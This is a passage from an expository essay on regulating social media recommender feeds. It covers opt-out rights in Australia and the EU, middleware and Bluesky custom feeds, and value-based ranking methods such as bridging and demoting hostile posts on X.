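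This test has an advantage over a ban on profiling because it allows a feed that adapts to a person's stated wishes. If someone asked for more cycling videos, the platform could use the request without recording how long they watched each one. But the test doesn't restrict the ranking objective, so a platform could still order everything by total engagement. The Senate passed a version in July 2024 as part of a package on children's online safety, but the House of Representatives did not vote on it before that Congress ended. China has required an off switch since 2022.

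Australia has gone furthest towards a forced choice. On 8 September 2026, its government published a draft law for a plan called "My Feed, My Way". According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My Feed, My Way* (2026), platforms would have to notify new and existing users and let them choose their default feed. People over 16 could choose personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a "genuine and enduring choice", according to Michigan Public's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026), so the government also seems to intend the option to last.

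The announcement doesn't specify what happens to someone who dismisses the notification. If that person gets the profiled feed, the forced choice is really just a more prominent opt-out. Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* reports that the Greens wanted platforms to obtain explicit consent before showing anyone algorithmic content. Pearlman (2026) reports in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* that most experts also preferred that approach.

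Parliament passed the law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November, after the government made a deal with the Greens. The votes were 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026). The deal raised the maximum penalty to A$109.2 million or 5% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For Meta, 5% of 2024 revenue would be about $8.2 billion, hundreds of times the Dutch maximum, although a court would decide the actual amount.

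Australians do not have the new choice yet. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) reports that the law requires platforms to let users turn algorithms off. But *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (GeekRadar, 2026) explains that the law lets the communications minister decide which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work. The government was still consulting on those rules when the law passed, and the wider duty of care has a 12-month transition period. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, has promised to repeal the law if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election. Taylor and the US ambassador call the law a threat to lawful speech, but that objection applies mainly to the wider duty to prevent harm, since a choice of feed leaves every post available.

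The rules will also have to define what people are switching off. The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026) describes the alternative as an "algorithm-less feed", but sorting posts by date also takes an algorithm. The Australian Government's September draft, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), defined a recommender feature as one that selects material using any information associated with a user's account. Read literally, this includes a chronological feed, because the list of accounts someone follows is information associated with their account. Under the plan as the government describes it, the feed would show posts from followed accounts, but their order isn't specified, so a platform might be able to rank them by predicted engagement. Choosing this feed wouldn't necessarily stop the platform from collecting data.

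### How many people switch

The best-known opt-out figure comes from Twitter, which in early 2016 introduced a timeline that put selected tweets at the top, and then turned it on for everyone. In a letter to shareholders that spring, the company reported that about 2% of people with the new timeline had opted out. Statt quotes the letter in *Twitter says barely anyone disables its algorithmic timeline* and explains that the figure was so low because opting out meant finding and unchecking a box labelled "Show me the best Tweets first" in the account settings, and because some people may not have known they had the new timeline.

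Seven years later, 24% of the participants in Gauthier's experiment on X were already using the chronological feed when the study began. This doesn't mean that demand for such feeds had grown twelvefold. The figures differ for several reasons:

- The 2% measured how many people had changed a setting, soon after Twitter turned it on for all users. The 24% measured which feed people were using after years of having a choice.
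- Twitter counted its own users. The researchers' sample covered only Americans who used X regularly.
- By 2023 the chronological feed had its own tab, which is much easier to find than a box in the settings.
- The 2016 timeline mostly moved some tweets up. The 2023 For You feed also included many posts from accounts people didn't follow, so there was more to get away from.

Neither figure measures what share of people would prefer a non-profiled feed if both options were equally easy to choose. The default could matter as much here as it did for Meta's setting that hides like counts. A law that turned profiling off by default could greatly increase the use of non-profiled feeds without changing anyone's opinion of them.

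European figures would be more useful, because very large platforms in the EU have had to offer the option since 2023. But public evidence is so scarce that in August 2025 the Commission was inviting bids for research on several questions, including how often people switch to a recommender that doesn't use profiling. Fabbri ends his account of the Dutch case by asking whether people will use the control that Bits of Freedom won for them.

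Meta could probably now measure how much the design matters by comparing how use of the chronological feed changed in the Netherlands and Belgium. Its Dutch users have had a lasting and visible choice since January 2026, while its Belgian users have not. The 4% of users who kept the old interface until March would be an even better comparison group if Meta picked them at random. A regulator that wanted to know whether a control works could require Meta to publish these usage figures.

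### What switching off costs

For users, the clearest drawback of switching personalisation off is that recommendations match their interests less well. In an invented example, 80 of 100 people like football and the other 20 like cycling. Each person has a 20% chance of clicking on a video about the sport they like and a 2% chance of clicking on one about the other.

| | With profiling | Without profiling |
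| --- | --- | --- |
| What people see | Their own sport | Football |
| Clicks from football fans | 16 | 16 |
| Clicks from cycling fans | 4 | 0.4 |
| People shown the cycling video | 20 | 0 |

Without profiling, the recommender has to make the same prediction for everyone. Football has a higher average chance of being clicked (16.4% against 5.6%), so everyone gets football. Total clicks fall by only 18%, but the cycling fans' clicks fall by 90% and the person who makes cycling videos loses their whole audience.

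*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Sun, Yuan and colleagues, reports a similar pattern in an experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese shopping company. From more than half a million customers, the company picked a random group and stopped using their personal data to choose the products they saw on its home page. The recommendations became concentrated on fewer products, and these customers clicked, browsed and bought much less. Sellers of niche products lost more than other sellers.

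The experiment probably overstates how much a social media company would lose from an off switch. Alibaba removed the data for people who hadn't asked for this, whereas people who use an off switch presumably expect to like the result. Shoppers on a home page also haven't chosen a list of accounts to follow, which can partly replace profiling. A chronological feed would still show cycling videos to the cycling fans if they followed accounts that post them. The Alibaba result seems more relevant to TikTok's popularity feed, or to a YouTube home page filled with popular videos, than to the Following feed on X.

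Chronological feeds greatly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram, but switching off X's algorithm had no significant effect on use in Gauthier's experiment, which used a cruder measure than recorded time. Chronological feeds can also have drawbacks that users don't notice, such as more untrustworthy content on Facebook.

People who spend less time in an app usually see fewer advertisements, so companies have a reason to make the non-personalised alternative unattractive. Some of its drawbacks for users come from the company's design and not from the lack of profiling. Instagram could offer a chronological feed without making direct messages harder to reach, and YouTube could offer one and still keep a record of what people watched. A user who tries such a feed and switches back after a day may be doing so because of these drawbacks, but in the company's data it will look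 like a preference for profiling.

### Does an available exit discipline the company?

One argument for the right is that it benefits everyone, including people who never use it. The company has a reason to keep the ranking good, because if it becomes bad enough, people will switch it off and the company will lose money. The strength of this incentive depends on how many more people would switch if the ranking got worse, so it can work even when few have switched already. In an ordinary market, a few customers who are ready to leave can restrain a seller in the same way.

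Another invented example shows how many users might have to switch off before an unpopular change reduces a platform's revenue. A platform has 100 million users and earns $10 a year from each person on the profiled feed and $7 from each person who has switched it off. With 2% switched off, it earns $994 million a year. It then makes a change that users dislike, but which raises revenue from each person on the profiled feed by 1%. If the share who switch off rises to 3%, the platform still earns more than before, about $1,001 million. Its revenue would fall below the original $994 million only if more than about 5.2% switched off.

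The result is different if unhappy users quit the platform instead. If 2% of the 100 million leave, the company earns $980 million. If the same change drives out another 1%, revenue falls slightly, to $979.7 million. An off switch can therefore weaken the company's financial incentive to avoid an unpopular ranking, because people who would otherwise have left stay as somewhat less profitable users. That may be good for those people, who keep their friends and messages.

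In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and that they would have complained most effectively if they had stayed. On X, users who had chosen the chronological feed were better educated and more interested in news than other users. If such people no longer see the profiled feed, they are less likely to notice when it gets worse.

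When someone switches off personalised recommendations, the company also doesn't learn whether they objected to the profiling, the partisan attacks or the betting videos. If few people switch off, it can treat that as approval. Twitter told its shareholders about the 2% in the same passage where it took rising engagement as a sign that the new timeline had improved people's experience. But it had turned that timeline on for everyone and put the off switch in a settings menu.

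The premise seems weak for a feature that few people use and that costs the company little when they do. It would be stronger if switching personalised recommendations off were as easy as leaving them on, if the choice lasted, and if companies had to publish how many people switched and how many came back. Even then, only users could discipline the company, so the councillor and the shopkeeper from the earlier cases, who were harmed by other people's feeds, would still depend on those people to switch them off.

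The right is better justified by what it does for the people who use it. The Amsterdam court held that people who choose a non-profiled feed are entitled to keep it, without asking whether enough people would choose one to change Meta's behaviour. This justification holds even if only 2% of users choose such a feed.

An off switch can also help researchers, courts and regulators hold a company to account, because it gives them a baseline for judging the company's ranking. It can do this even if few people use it and it hardly affects revenue. If X removed its chronological feed, for example, nobody outside the company could repeat Gauthier's experiment.

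## Replacing the platform's recommender with one the user chooses

Someone who switches off personalised recommendations still gets whatever feed the platform offers instead. Middleware would let them choose a feed made by somebody else. Middleware is third-party software that sits between a platform and its users and ranks or filters the platform's content. A person could stay on Facebook, with the same friends, while a newspaper, a church or a start-up decided the order of the posts.

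### From a Senate hearing to Bluesky

The software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram proposed an early version of the idea to the US Senate in June 2019. In *Testimony before the Senate Subcommittee on Communications, Technology, Innovation, and the Internet*, Wolfram (2019) argued that inspecting recommenders would achieve little, because nobody can explain in readable terms how a large machine-learning model works or prove that it will never show something bad. He proposed that users instead choose whom to trust. They could pick a "final ranking provider", which would order the platform's posts itself, or a "constraint provider", which would set conditions for the platform's own ranking, such as equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning items.

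Two months later, the technology writer Mike Masnick published a more radical plan in his essay "Protocols, Not Platforms". He wanted to replace platforms with shared protocols, which are public technical rules like those behind email, so that many companies could offer apps and filters for the same posts. Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, cited the essay that December when he announced the project that became the social network Bluesky.

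A Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama popularised the term "middleware" in 2020. The group worried less about bad posts than about a few companies' power to amplify or silence political speech. It compared that power to a loaded gun left on a table (quoted in Keller, 2021). In *The Future of Platform Power*, Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer, supports middleware but names four problems that its advocates have to solve: technology, revenue, the cost of moderation and the privacy of users' friends.

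In the same exchange of essays, also titled *The Future of Platform Power*, Fukuyama (2021) accepted most of these points and proposed a lighter version instead. Middleware would label or rank political content on top of the platform's feed, and the platform would still filter out pornography and graphic violence. In *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, Hogg, DiResta and colleagues (2024) returned to the idea after Bluesky and similar networks had begun using it, and concluded that on the big platforms it still depended on the companies' cooperation.

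### How an outside ranker would work

Wolfram's version with ranking providers would work roughly like this:

1. The platform gathers candidate posts and describes each post, and the user, with a list of numbers called features.
2. The provider's developers study examples in advance to learn what the features mean.
3. When the user opens the app, the platform sends the features to the ranker that the user has chosen.
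4. The ranker scores the posts and returns an order.
5. The platform displays the posts in that order, adds advertisements and pays the provider a commission.

Suppose the viewer in the earlier example chooses a ranker run by the local newspaper. The ranker gives 2 points to news about the town and 1 point to a friend's post, and it subtracts 2 points from partisan attacks. The local news report (C) comes first, then the friend's photo (A), then the attack (B). The platform's weight for replies no longer affects the order. But the platform still decides which posts reach the ranker, and if it discards the news report while gathering candidates, the newspaper's ranker can't recommend it.

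The ranker could run in three places:

| Where the ranker runs | Advantage | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The platform's servers | Personal data stays with the platform | The platform controls what the ranker can do |
| The provider's servers | The provider can use any method it likes | The provider receives personal data and pays for the computing |
| The user's device | It may not need the platform's permission | It can usually reorder only the posts the platform has already sent |

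Wolfram preferred the platform's servers, to avoid spreading private information among many companies. *Designing standardized pluggable recommender systems*, a short proposal from 2022, warns that if the data stays with the platform, the ranker may only be able to adjust a few controls that the platform has chosen in advance. A ranker that fetches the data itself has more freedom but must move a lot of data quickly.

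Bluesky's custom feeds run on their creators' servers or those of feed-hosting companies. The server returns a list of post identifiers, and Bluesky's app fetches and displays the posts.

### Is choice enough?

The argument that user choice makes other kinds of accountability unnecessary runs as follows:

1. People can judge which rankers are good.
2. They will switch away from bad ones.
3. Competition for users will therefore discipline the providers.
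4. If a ranker does harm, the harm falls on the person who chose it.
5. So nobody else needs to hold providers to account.

Few supporters of middleware would accept all of this. Zuckerman and Brickman (2025), in *Improving Social Media with Middleware*, present middleware as a complement to regulation and want the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to oversee it. But they say that one person's use of middleware usually neither helps nor harms other users. If that were always true, there would be much less need for anyone but a ranker's users to judge it.

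### Judging a ranker and leaving it

Wolfram proposes letting users choose a ranker because even experts can't explain a learned ranking. But this also makes it doubtful that users can judge rankers, since they can't explain the rankings either and have to go by the results or the provider's reputation. The results can mislead them because a feed doesn't show what it has left out. In the Reddit experiment, people rarely noticed that a post's position had affected whether they picked it. Popularity can also be misleading. Zuckerman and Brickman describe Reports+, an Instagram analytics app that has 339,000 ratings in Apple's store and has been accused in online warnings of collecting users' login details.

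Still, people choose newspapers by reputation, without auditing the newsroom, and they could choose rankers in a similar way. Keller imagines a family-friendly version of Facebook from Disney, or a trusted news organisation checking facts on Google News. A choice of rankers would also let people compare two orderings of the same posts, which a platform with one feed doesn't allow. This would help them judge whether a feed suits their taste more than whether it is accurate, because a reader can easily tell that a feed is dull, but not that its medical news is wrong.

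Switching rankers would be much easier than switching platforms, because users would keep the same friends. Someone who leaves Facebook for another network can't bring their friends unless the friends move too. But few people use the settings they already have, and choosing among hundreds of rankers takes more effort than pressing a button. If the platform's own ranking remained the default, most people would probably keep it.

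*Reimagining Social Media Through Middleware* (Singh, 2025) would therefore prohibit social media platforms from offering their own recommender. This would remove the platform's advantage, but someone would still have to decide what people see if they never choose a recommender. It would also take TikTok's recommender away from everyone who likes it.

### Simulated markets

A new ranker may have no data on the person who has just chosen it, which could discourage people from switching. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder have used simulations to study how much this matters and who gains from having a choice.

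Buhayh, McKinnie and Burke (2025), in *Decoupled Recommender Systems*, took the film preferences of 600 people and exaggerated the love of Westerns in a tenth of them and the indifference to Westerns in the rest. With a single recommender, the Western fans got poor recommendations. They did much better once they could switch to a second recommender that offered only Westerns. The other viewers did slightly worse, probably because some tried the Western recommender and got bad results.

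*Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (Buhayh, Canel and colleagues, 2026) combined each of three datasets, on films, books and video games, with three ranking methods and four rules for what happens to a person's profile when they switch recommenders, which made 36 scenarios. People with niche tastes did better than under a single recommender in 35 of them, with changes from −4% to +192%. Everyone else did better in only seven, though their losses were usually small. Creators of niche films and games mostly gained, but creators of niche books, who were already doing fairly well, lost in 10 of 12 scenarios.

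Niche users generally did better when people couldn't take their profiles with them, contrary to what the researchers expected. In one video game scenario, niche users' gain was 192% without profile transfer and 28% with it. This is probably because people who try the niche recommender out of curiosity bring profiles full of other interests, which makes its recommendations worse for the people it was built for. Choosing a recommender can therefore still be useful when a platform refuses to share profiles.

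The niche groups are small, however. Only 321 of the 16,160 video game users belonged to one. In the scenario with the 192% gain, these users' score rose from 0.104 to 0.303, while everyone else's fell from 0.174 to 0.168. The average score across all users fell by about 1%. The change may still be worthwhile to anyone who cares most about the people a general recommender serves badly.

These simulations can't show whether real people will switch, because simulated people switch automatically when their score drops too low and another recommender looks better. The score measures only how well the recommendations match a person's favourite genres, so a feed of false rumours would score very well with people who like rumours.

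### What it takes to compete

Competition disciplines providers only if there are enough of them and they can stay in business. Three of Keller's four problems concern this.

Keller asked whether newcomers could process a platform's enormous quantities of data remotely and match its service. Keller was cautiously optimistic, citing Wolfram's testimony and Twitter's own work on the idea. Fukuyama didn't know whether artificial intelligence would let small providers handle that much data.

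Funding the outside rankers is a harder problem. Fukuyama's group thought a law would have to force platforms to share some of their advertising income. Wolfram expected platforms to pay a commission, and suggested that competition between rankers could increase total revenue. The 2022 proposal mentions requiring rankers to show the platform's advertisements, or having the platform charge them a wholesale price. A share of advertising income would pay for the rankers' work, but it would also give them the same incentive as the platform to keep people scrolling.

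Moderation is expensive as well. Keller noted that Facebook used tens of thousands of people to moderate content in dozens of languages, which small providers can't match. Small providers might share some of the work. If a risqué Brazilian pop song goes viral, one organisation could translate the lyrics, and each provider could then decide how to rank it. But it is often hard to separate information from judgement, and a shared database could spread the big platforms' judgements to every provider.

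In the early 2000s, the Internet Content Rating Association planned a similar scheme, in which people would choose outside curators to filter the web for them. The curators never appeared, partly because the work was tedious and the scheme gave them no way to earn money.

Fukuyama's lighter version avoids much of this cost by leaving non-political moderation to the platforms. But the platforms then keep a lot of their power, and somebody has to decide which posts are political. Fukuyama acknowledged that this was difficult when even sport and mask-wearing had become political.

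A platform can also shut a provider out. Block Party, a tool that the engineer Tracy Chou released in 2018, let Twitter users block everyone who had liked or shared an abusive tweet. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company sharply raised the price of access to its data, and Block Party stopped offering mass blocking. Zuckerman and Brickman call middleware "a feature request with teeth", but the company was able to ignore this one.

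If providers do survive, they may merge until a few have the power the platforms have now. Singh replies that even a temporary disruption would encourage innovation, as antitrust cases against AT&T and Microsoft did. Singh may be right about innovation, but after such mergers users would again have few alternatives to a ranker they distrusted.

### What happened on Bluesky

Bluesky, which has more than 45 million users, introduced custom feeds in 2023. Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, collected data on 88,302 of them, made by 41,955 people. They also interviewed 24 feed creators and two developers of feed-building tools. Bluesky doesn't reveal who views a feed, so they counted the people who had liked a feed as its subscribers.

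| Subscribers | Approximate share of all feeds |
| --- | --- |
| None | 44% |
| 1 to 10 | 43% |
| 11 to 100 | 11% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 1.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.1% (121 feeds) |

Zhou and colleagues report a median of 3 subscribers per feed, but that figure appears to leave out the 39,233 feeds with no subscribers. Including them would probably lower the median to 1. The most popular feed had 50,757 subscribers.

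Likes undercount a feed's users, since anyone can read a feed without liking it. One creator recalled having to serve a million people at once during major events. A tiny feed isn't necessarily a failure, because some creators only wanted one for themselves, but a feed with three readers puts no pressure on a large one.

Most custom feeds are also very simple. They collect every post that contains certain words or hashtags, and 21 of the 24 creators built theirs with ready-made tools. Readers can judge a published list of keywords much more easily than a learned ranking. But some creators admitted they didn't fully understand their own filters, and many feeds run for long periods with little attention.

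So far, Bluesky hasn't solved Keller's revenue problem, and hardly anyone earns money from its custom feeds. The creator of one of its largest news feeds made about $2,000–3,000 in a year from advertisements and gave roughly half to related projects. A developer whose tool hosts thousands of feeds relied on about 150 sponsors, whose donations no longer covered the cost of the servers. Other feed creators objected to making money from posts, especially artwork, that weren't theirs.

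Bluesky also has better data than outside feed developers, because its own Discover feed can use clicks and views that they have mostly been unable to see. The company has begun to give them more of this data, and one feed creator said the change had made "real recommendation work" possible. Bluesky also controls how people find feeds, and another creator complained that the Feeds tab still showed new users the same top feeds as two years earlier.

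As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, For You, a personalised feed built by someone outside the company, became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. They saw this as a sign that even an open system can reproduce the centralised, personalised feeds it was meant to replace. Advocates of middleware had also hoped for this outcome, because an outsider built a sophisticated ranker and people freely chose it. Its success makes Keller's technological worry look less serious, at least on a network whose posts are public, but it also means that one developer may now influence what many people see.

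Users who dislike what a feed's creator does can leave, but they rarely say why. All the creators said feedback was uncommon, and a feed has no built-in way for readers to write to its creator. Some creators work around this with a pinned post or a separate chat group. Creators who get complaints often act on them, but they alone decide whether to.

### People who did not choose

The claim that harm falls on the person who chooses the ranker is the weakest part of the argument. One reason is Keller's fourth problem, which is that a provider needs to see posts the user's friends have shared privately in order to rank a Facebook feed well. Keller imagines a cousin who posts breastfeeding pictures for a few friends and writes false comments about vaccines under someone else's private post. The user can agree to let the provider see their own data, but can't give that consent on the cousin's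 behalf.

Fukuyama argued that providers shouldn't see private posts without permission from the people who shared them. This protects the cousin, but it also prevents the ranker from doing anything about the vaccine comments. Keller estimated that the ranker might also miss content from more than 80% of Facebook users, though only about 13% of posts on Twitter. Asking every friend for consent would send people too many requests from companies they had never heard of. Letting providers take the data without asking would repeat the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an app passed data about its users' friends to a political consultancy.

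The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Third Party Social Media Middleware Can Protect Contextual Privacy* proposes a technical solution in which middleware is divided into levels, so that small rankers could work without holding sensitive data. Running rankers on the platform's servers has a similar advantage. Both arrangements protect privacy but make rankers somewhat less independent, because they rely on whoever holds the data. Singh would add a data protection law, licences for providers and audits.

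A ranker can also hurt the councillor and the shopkeeper from the earlier cases even if no private data leaks. Competition could make the harm worse if the feed with the most sensational accusations attracts the most readers.

Critics have a similar worry about democracy. Tech Policy Press' *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media* summarises an objection to Fukuyama's plan as "fragmentation by design", meaning that people who choose separate rankers would have less of a shared public life and become more polarised. The simulated Twitter feed built from people's stated wishes gives this fear some support, because it kept posts attacking the other side. Wolfram suggested letting people take 80% of their feed from their usual ranker and 20% from one with a very different outlook. This would be easy to build, but the people who most need it seem the least likely to choose it.

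Fukuyama replied that neither governments nor companies have a legitimate right to suppress lawful speech because it is toxic. Middleware was supposed to reduce the platforms' power over speech, not to eliminate bad speech. This is a serious defence of middleware, but it doesn't support the claim that only the people who choose a recommender are hurt by it. The defence is that the alternatives are worse, even though other people will suffer some harm.

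### Three legal routes

An outsider who builds a ranker for a large platform without its permission risks a lawsuit. Keller recounts that Power Ventures let people combine feeds from several social networks in one place until Facebook sued it under anti-hacking law and put it out of business.

One legal route is to protect such tools from lawsuits, and Ethan Zuckerman tried to get that protection in advance. Louis Barclay had made Unfollow Everything, a browser extension that unfollowed all of a person's friends, groups and pages on Facebook. This emptied the feed without ending the friendships. Barclay withdrew the extension in 2021 after Facebook threatened legal action. Zuckerman wanted to release a new version and study its effects, so in May 2024 he asked a federal court in California to declare it lawful.

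Zuckerman v. Meta relied on a little-used part of Section 230, the US law that shields online services from many claims over what their users post. This part protects people who supply the technical means to restrict access to objectionable material. In November 2024, the judge dismissed the case because Zuckerman hadn't built the tool yet. The judge didn't decide whether the law would protect it, and left Zuckerman free to sue again. A victory would have protected the tool from legal claims by Meta, but it wouldn't have obliged Meta to give anyone data or to keep its website compatible with the tool.

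Lawmakers can also require platforms to cooperate. Utah's Digital Choice Act, signed in March 2025 with a starting date of 1 July 2026, requires social media companies to let people move their data, including their connections, to other services. It also requires the companies to exchange data with those services through open protocols. This could help someone switch to a network with a better ranking without losing touch with friends. But the act mainly covers moving between services, and doesn't expressly give people a right to use another ranker on Facebook.

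The most ambitious route is to separate hosting from ranking. In Europe, the free expression group ARTICLE 19 has proposed requiring the largest platforms to let outside companies offer rankings to their users. Legislators didn't include this in the DSA, so a platform can itself supply the required ranking option that doesn't use profiling.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, requires messaging services to work with one another. It also required the European Commission to consider, in a review due by May 2026, whether to extend that duty to social networks. Hogg and colleagues expected the act's rules on moving and exchanging data to help middleware grow. But even if Facebook had to exchange posts with other networks, it could still rank its own users' feeds as it liked. Singh's plan goes further than ARTICLE 19's because it would require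 platforms to stop ranking posts themselves and to give all providers the same access to data.

### A false rumour in a popular feed

Suppose a volunteer runs a custom feed on Bluesky called Town News, which has 20,000 regular readers. It collects every post that mentions the town and ranks them by number of replies. Someone falsely claims in a post that the police have arrested the town's councillor for bribery. The councillor has no Bluesky account. Hundreds of people reply to the post, so it stays at the top of the feed for two days.

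The author should answer for the lie, but may be anonymous. The volunteer can say they never saw the post, the company that hosts the feed can say it only ran the volunteer's rule, and Bluesky can say the feed isn't its own. This is the problem of many hands again, with more parties involved than on a platform that does its own ranking.

A fair division of responsibility would depend on what each of them controls. The volunteer chose to put the posts with the most replies first, so they should be able to justify that rule. They can't read every post before it appears, but once someone tells them about the rumour, they should answer for leaving it up, since blocking an account from a feed takes seconds. It is reasonable to expect more of a creator who approves each post by hand or makes a living from the feed.

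Bluesky should be accountable for continuing to host the post after a complaint. It is also better placed than the volunteer to estimate how many people saw the rumour and to show them a correction, and it can put the councillor in touch with the volunteer.

The councillor can't make any of this happen by choosing a different feed. Bluesky's users can report a feed to the company, which could then remove it. That might work well here, but it would make the volunteer answerable mainly to the platform, and middleware was supposed to reduce the platform's power over speech.

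The councillor could also sue. In the United States, Section 230 would give the volunteer and Bluesky a strong defence, though lawyers disagree about how far it covers ranking. An August 2026 ruling in California v. Meta has made that defence less useful to small services, because a federal appeals panel held that a company can't immediately appeal when a lower court denies it Section 230 immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that services of every size will have to fight long and expensive cases as a result.

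Meta can afford such a case. A volunteer who earns nothing from Town News would probably delete the feed as soon as a lawyer's letter arrived. That would get rid of the rumour quickly, but a councillor the police really had arrested could send the same letter to get a true report deleted.

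## Building public values into the ranking

Changing the ranking objective affects everyone's feed, including those of people who never open a settings menu, so it could limit the spread of the rumour about the councillor, which a choice of feeds can't do. Several research groups have therefore built recommenders that reward something besides engagement, such as compassion, reliable news or approval from both political sides.

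### Turning a value into a number

A recommender sorts posts by numbers, so somebody has to turn a value like compassion into one. This takes three steps:

1. Write a definition that a reader could apply to a single post.
2. Have a classifier or language model score posts by that definition, and compare its scores with people's.
3. Multiply each score by a weight and add the result to the ranking objective.

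Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, did this for a library of values. They started with 145 values from six academic lists, including a classic psychological survey and a study of what Reddit communities care about. They first dropped the many values that can't be scored for a single post, such as "control over your recommender", which is a property of a platform, and "diversity of content", which is a property of a whole feed. They then merged values that tended to appear in the same posts, which left 78.

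Dropping diversity is a loss, because ten excellent reports from the same newspaper could each score well on the remaining values and still make a poor feed.

In Alexandria, a language model scores each post 0, 1 or 2 for how strongly it expresses each value. For 12 of the values, the researchers compared the model's ratings with those of five people. The model's average error was 0.45 on the three-point scale, compared with 0.61 for a single human rater judged against the other four, so it is about as good as one person. However, its ratings matched theirs on whether a value was present only 81.2% of the time.

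A classifier can also measure the wrong thing. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) planned to reward nuance, but dropped their nuance classifier after finding that it mostly detected long comments. They also dropped their profanity classifier because it flagged too many constructive posts.

### Three formulas for bridging

Bridging-based ranking favours items that people who usually disagree both approve of. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) describe its goal as increasing understanding and trust across divides, not ending disagreement. Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to misleading posts, already works this way. X shows a note only if people with differing viewpoints have rated it helpful.

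To use bridging in a feed, a company has to combine the approval of different groups into one score. In the table, two equally large political groups have given the three invented posts different levels of approval:

| Post | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Lower of the two | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: friend's photo | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| B: partisan attack | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.550 | 0.15 | 0.143 |
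| C: local news report | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.45 | 0.270 |

The average puts the attack first, the lower of the two scores puts the photo first, and the product puts the news report first. With the average, group 1's enthusiasm for the attack makes up for group 2's dislike of it. Using the lower score gives each group something close to a veto. The product is the chance that two people, one picked at random from each group, would both approve. Ranking by the product lets the news report's extra support in group 2 outweigh its slightly weaker support in group 1.

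The formulas differ in how far they let one group's enthusiasm outweigh another group's dislike. Choosing between them is a political decision, and mathematics can't show which one is right.

The choice of groups matters just as much. If the company divided the same people by age, and age was unrelated to their politics, about 55% of both the young and the old would approve of the attack, so it would come first under all three formulas. Polis, a tool that governments have used for public consultations, avoids choosing the groups in advance by sorting people into two to five clusters according to how they vote on each other's comments. Somebody still has to decide which comments people vote on and whether a division between the clusters is worth bridging.

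The company must also decide how much weight to give bridging relative to engagement. With weights of 1, 10 and 5 for likes, replies and shares, the posts' engagement scores were 0.45 (A), 1.10 (B) and 0.43 (C). If the company adds twice the lower approval score, the photo beats the attack by 1.45 to 1.40. If it adds twice the product instead, the attack stays well ahead. The news report overtakes the attack only when the product is multiplied by more than about 5.3. A company could therefore truthfully announce that it had added bridging to its ranking without changing the order of these posts.

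### What people agree on can be wrong

Ovadya and Thorburn point out that left and right may share a prejudice against a minority. If the shopkeeper from the earlier case belongs to an unpopular group, 70% of each political side might approve of the false accusation. The accusation would then rank above all three posts in the table under every formula. An accuracy score is the obvious remedy, but someone would also have to define accuracy and choose its weight.

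Bridging can also rank an important post too low. Suppose a report reveals that the water in one poor neighbourhood is unsafe, and 90% of residents approve of it but only 20% of people elsewhere do. If the company treats these as the two groups, the report ranks below the friend's photo whether the company uses the lower score (0.20) or the product (0.18). Ovadya and Thorburn cite critics who worry about this effect across a whole society, because conflict has often driven social change. Bridging may also favour bland posts such as cat videos, which almost everyone approves of. Organised groups can also use fake accounts to imitate approval from the other side.

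Approval is only an indirect measure of better relations, and even direct measures can conflict. Ovadya and Thorburn mention an experiment in which one intervention reduced hostility between American partisans but increased their support for political violence.

### Moving hostile posts on X

A company can also rank the most hostile posts lower without moving bridging posts up. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested this on 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They needed no help from X, because participants installed a browser extension that reordered the For You feed before it appeared.

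The study's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, lists eight kinds of content that the researchers considered harmful to democracy, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. A language model counted how many of the eight each political post expressed, and the researchers treated a post with at least four as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds at the start.

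The experiment lasted ten days, but the extension changed the feeds only in the last seven. It pushed hostile posts down for one group and inserted more of them for another, and each group had its own control group. The researchers then asked participants how warmly they felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Change to the feed | Change in hostile posts seen | Warmth towards the other party | 95% confidence interval |
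| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile posts moved down | −91.2% | +2.11 points | 0.15 to 4.06 |
| Hostile posts added | +23.1% | −2.48 points | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of the average rise in American polarization. The changes are smaller than that comparison suggests, because the yearly rise is under a point. Both confidence intervals also come close to zero. But the two effects point in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts cause hostile feelings, and the researchers found no sign that the effects differed between Democrats and Republicans.

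People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, though not in the survey afterwards. They didn't use X significantly less, or like and share significantly fewer posts, though a larger study might detect a small drop.

Turning off X's algorithm had no effect on affective polarization in Gauthier's experiment. A chronological feed may change too many things at once, or leave too many hostile posts in place, whereas Piccardi's extension removed nearly all of them from view. Still, nobody knows whether the change in feelings lasted beyond the week.

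### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

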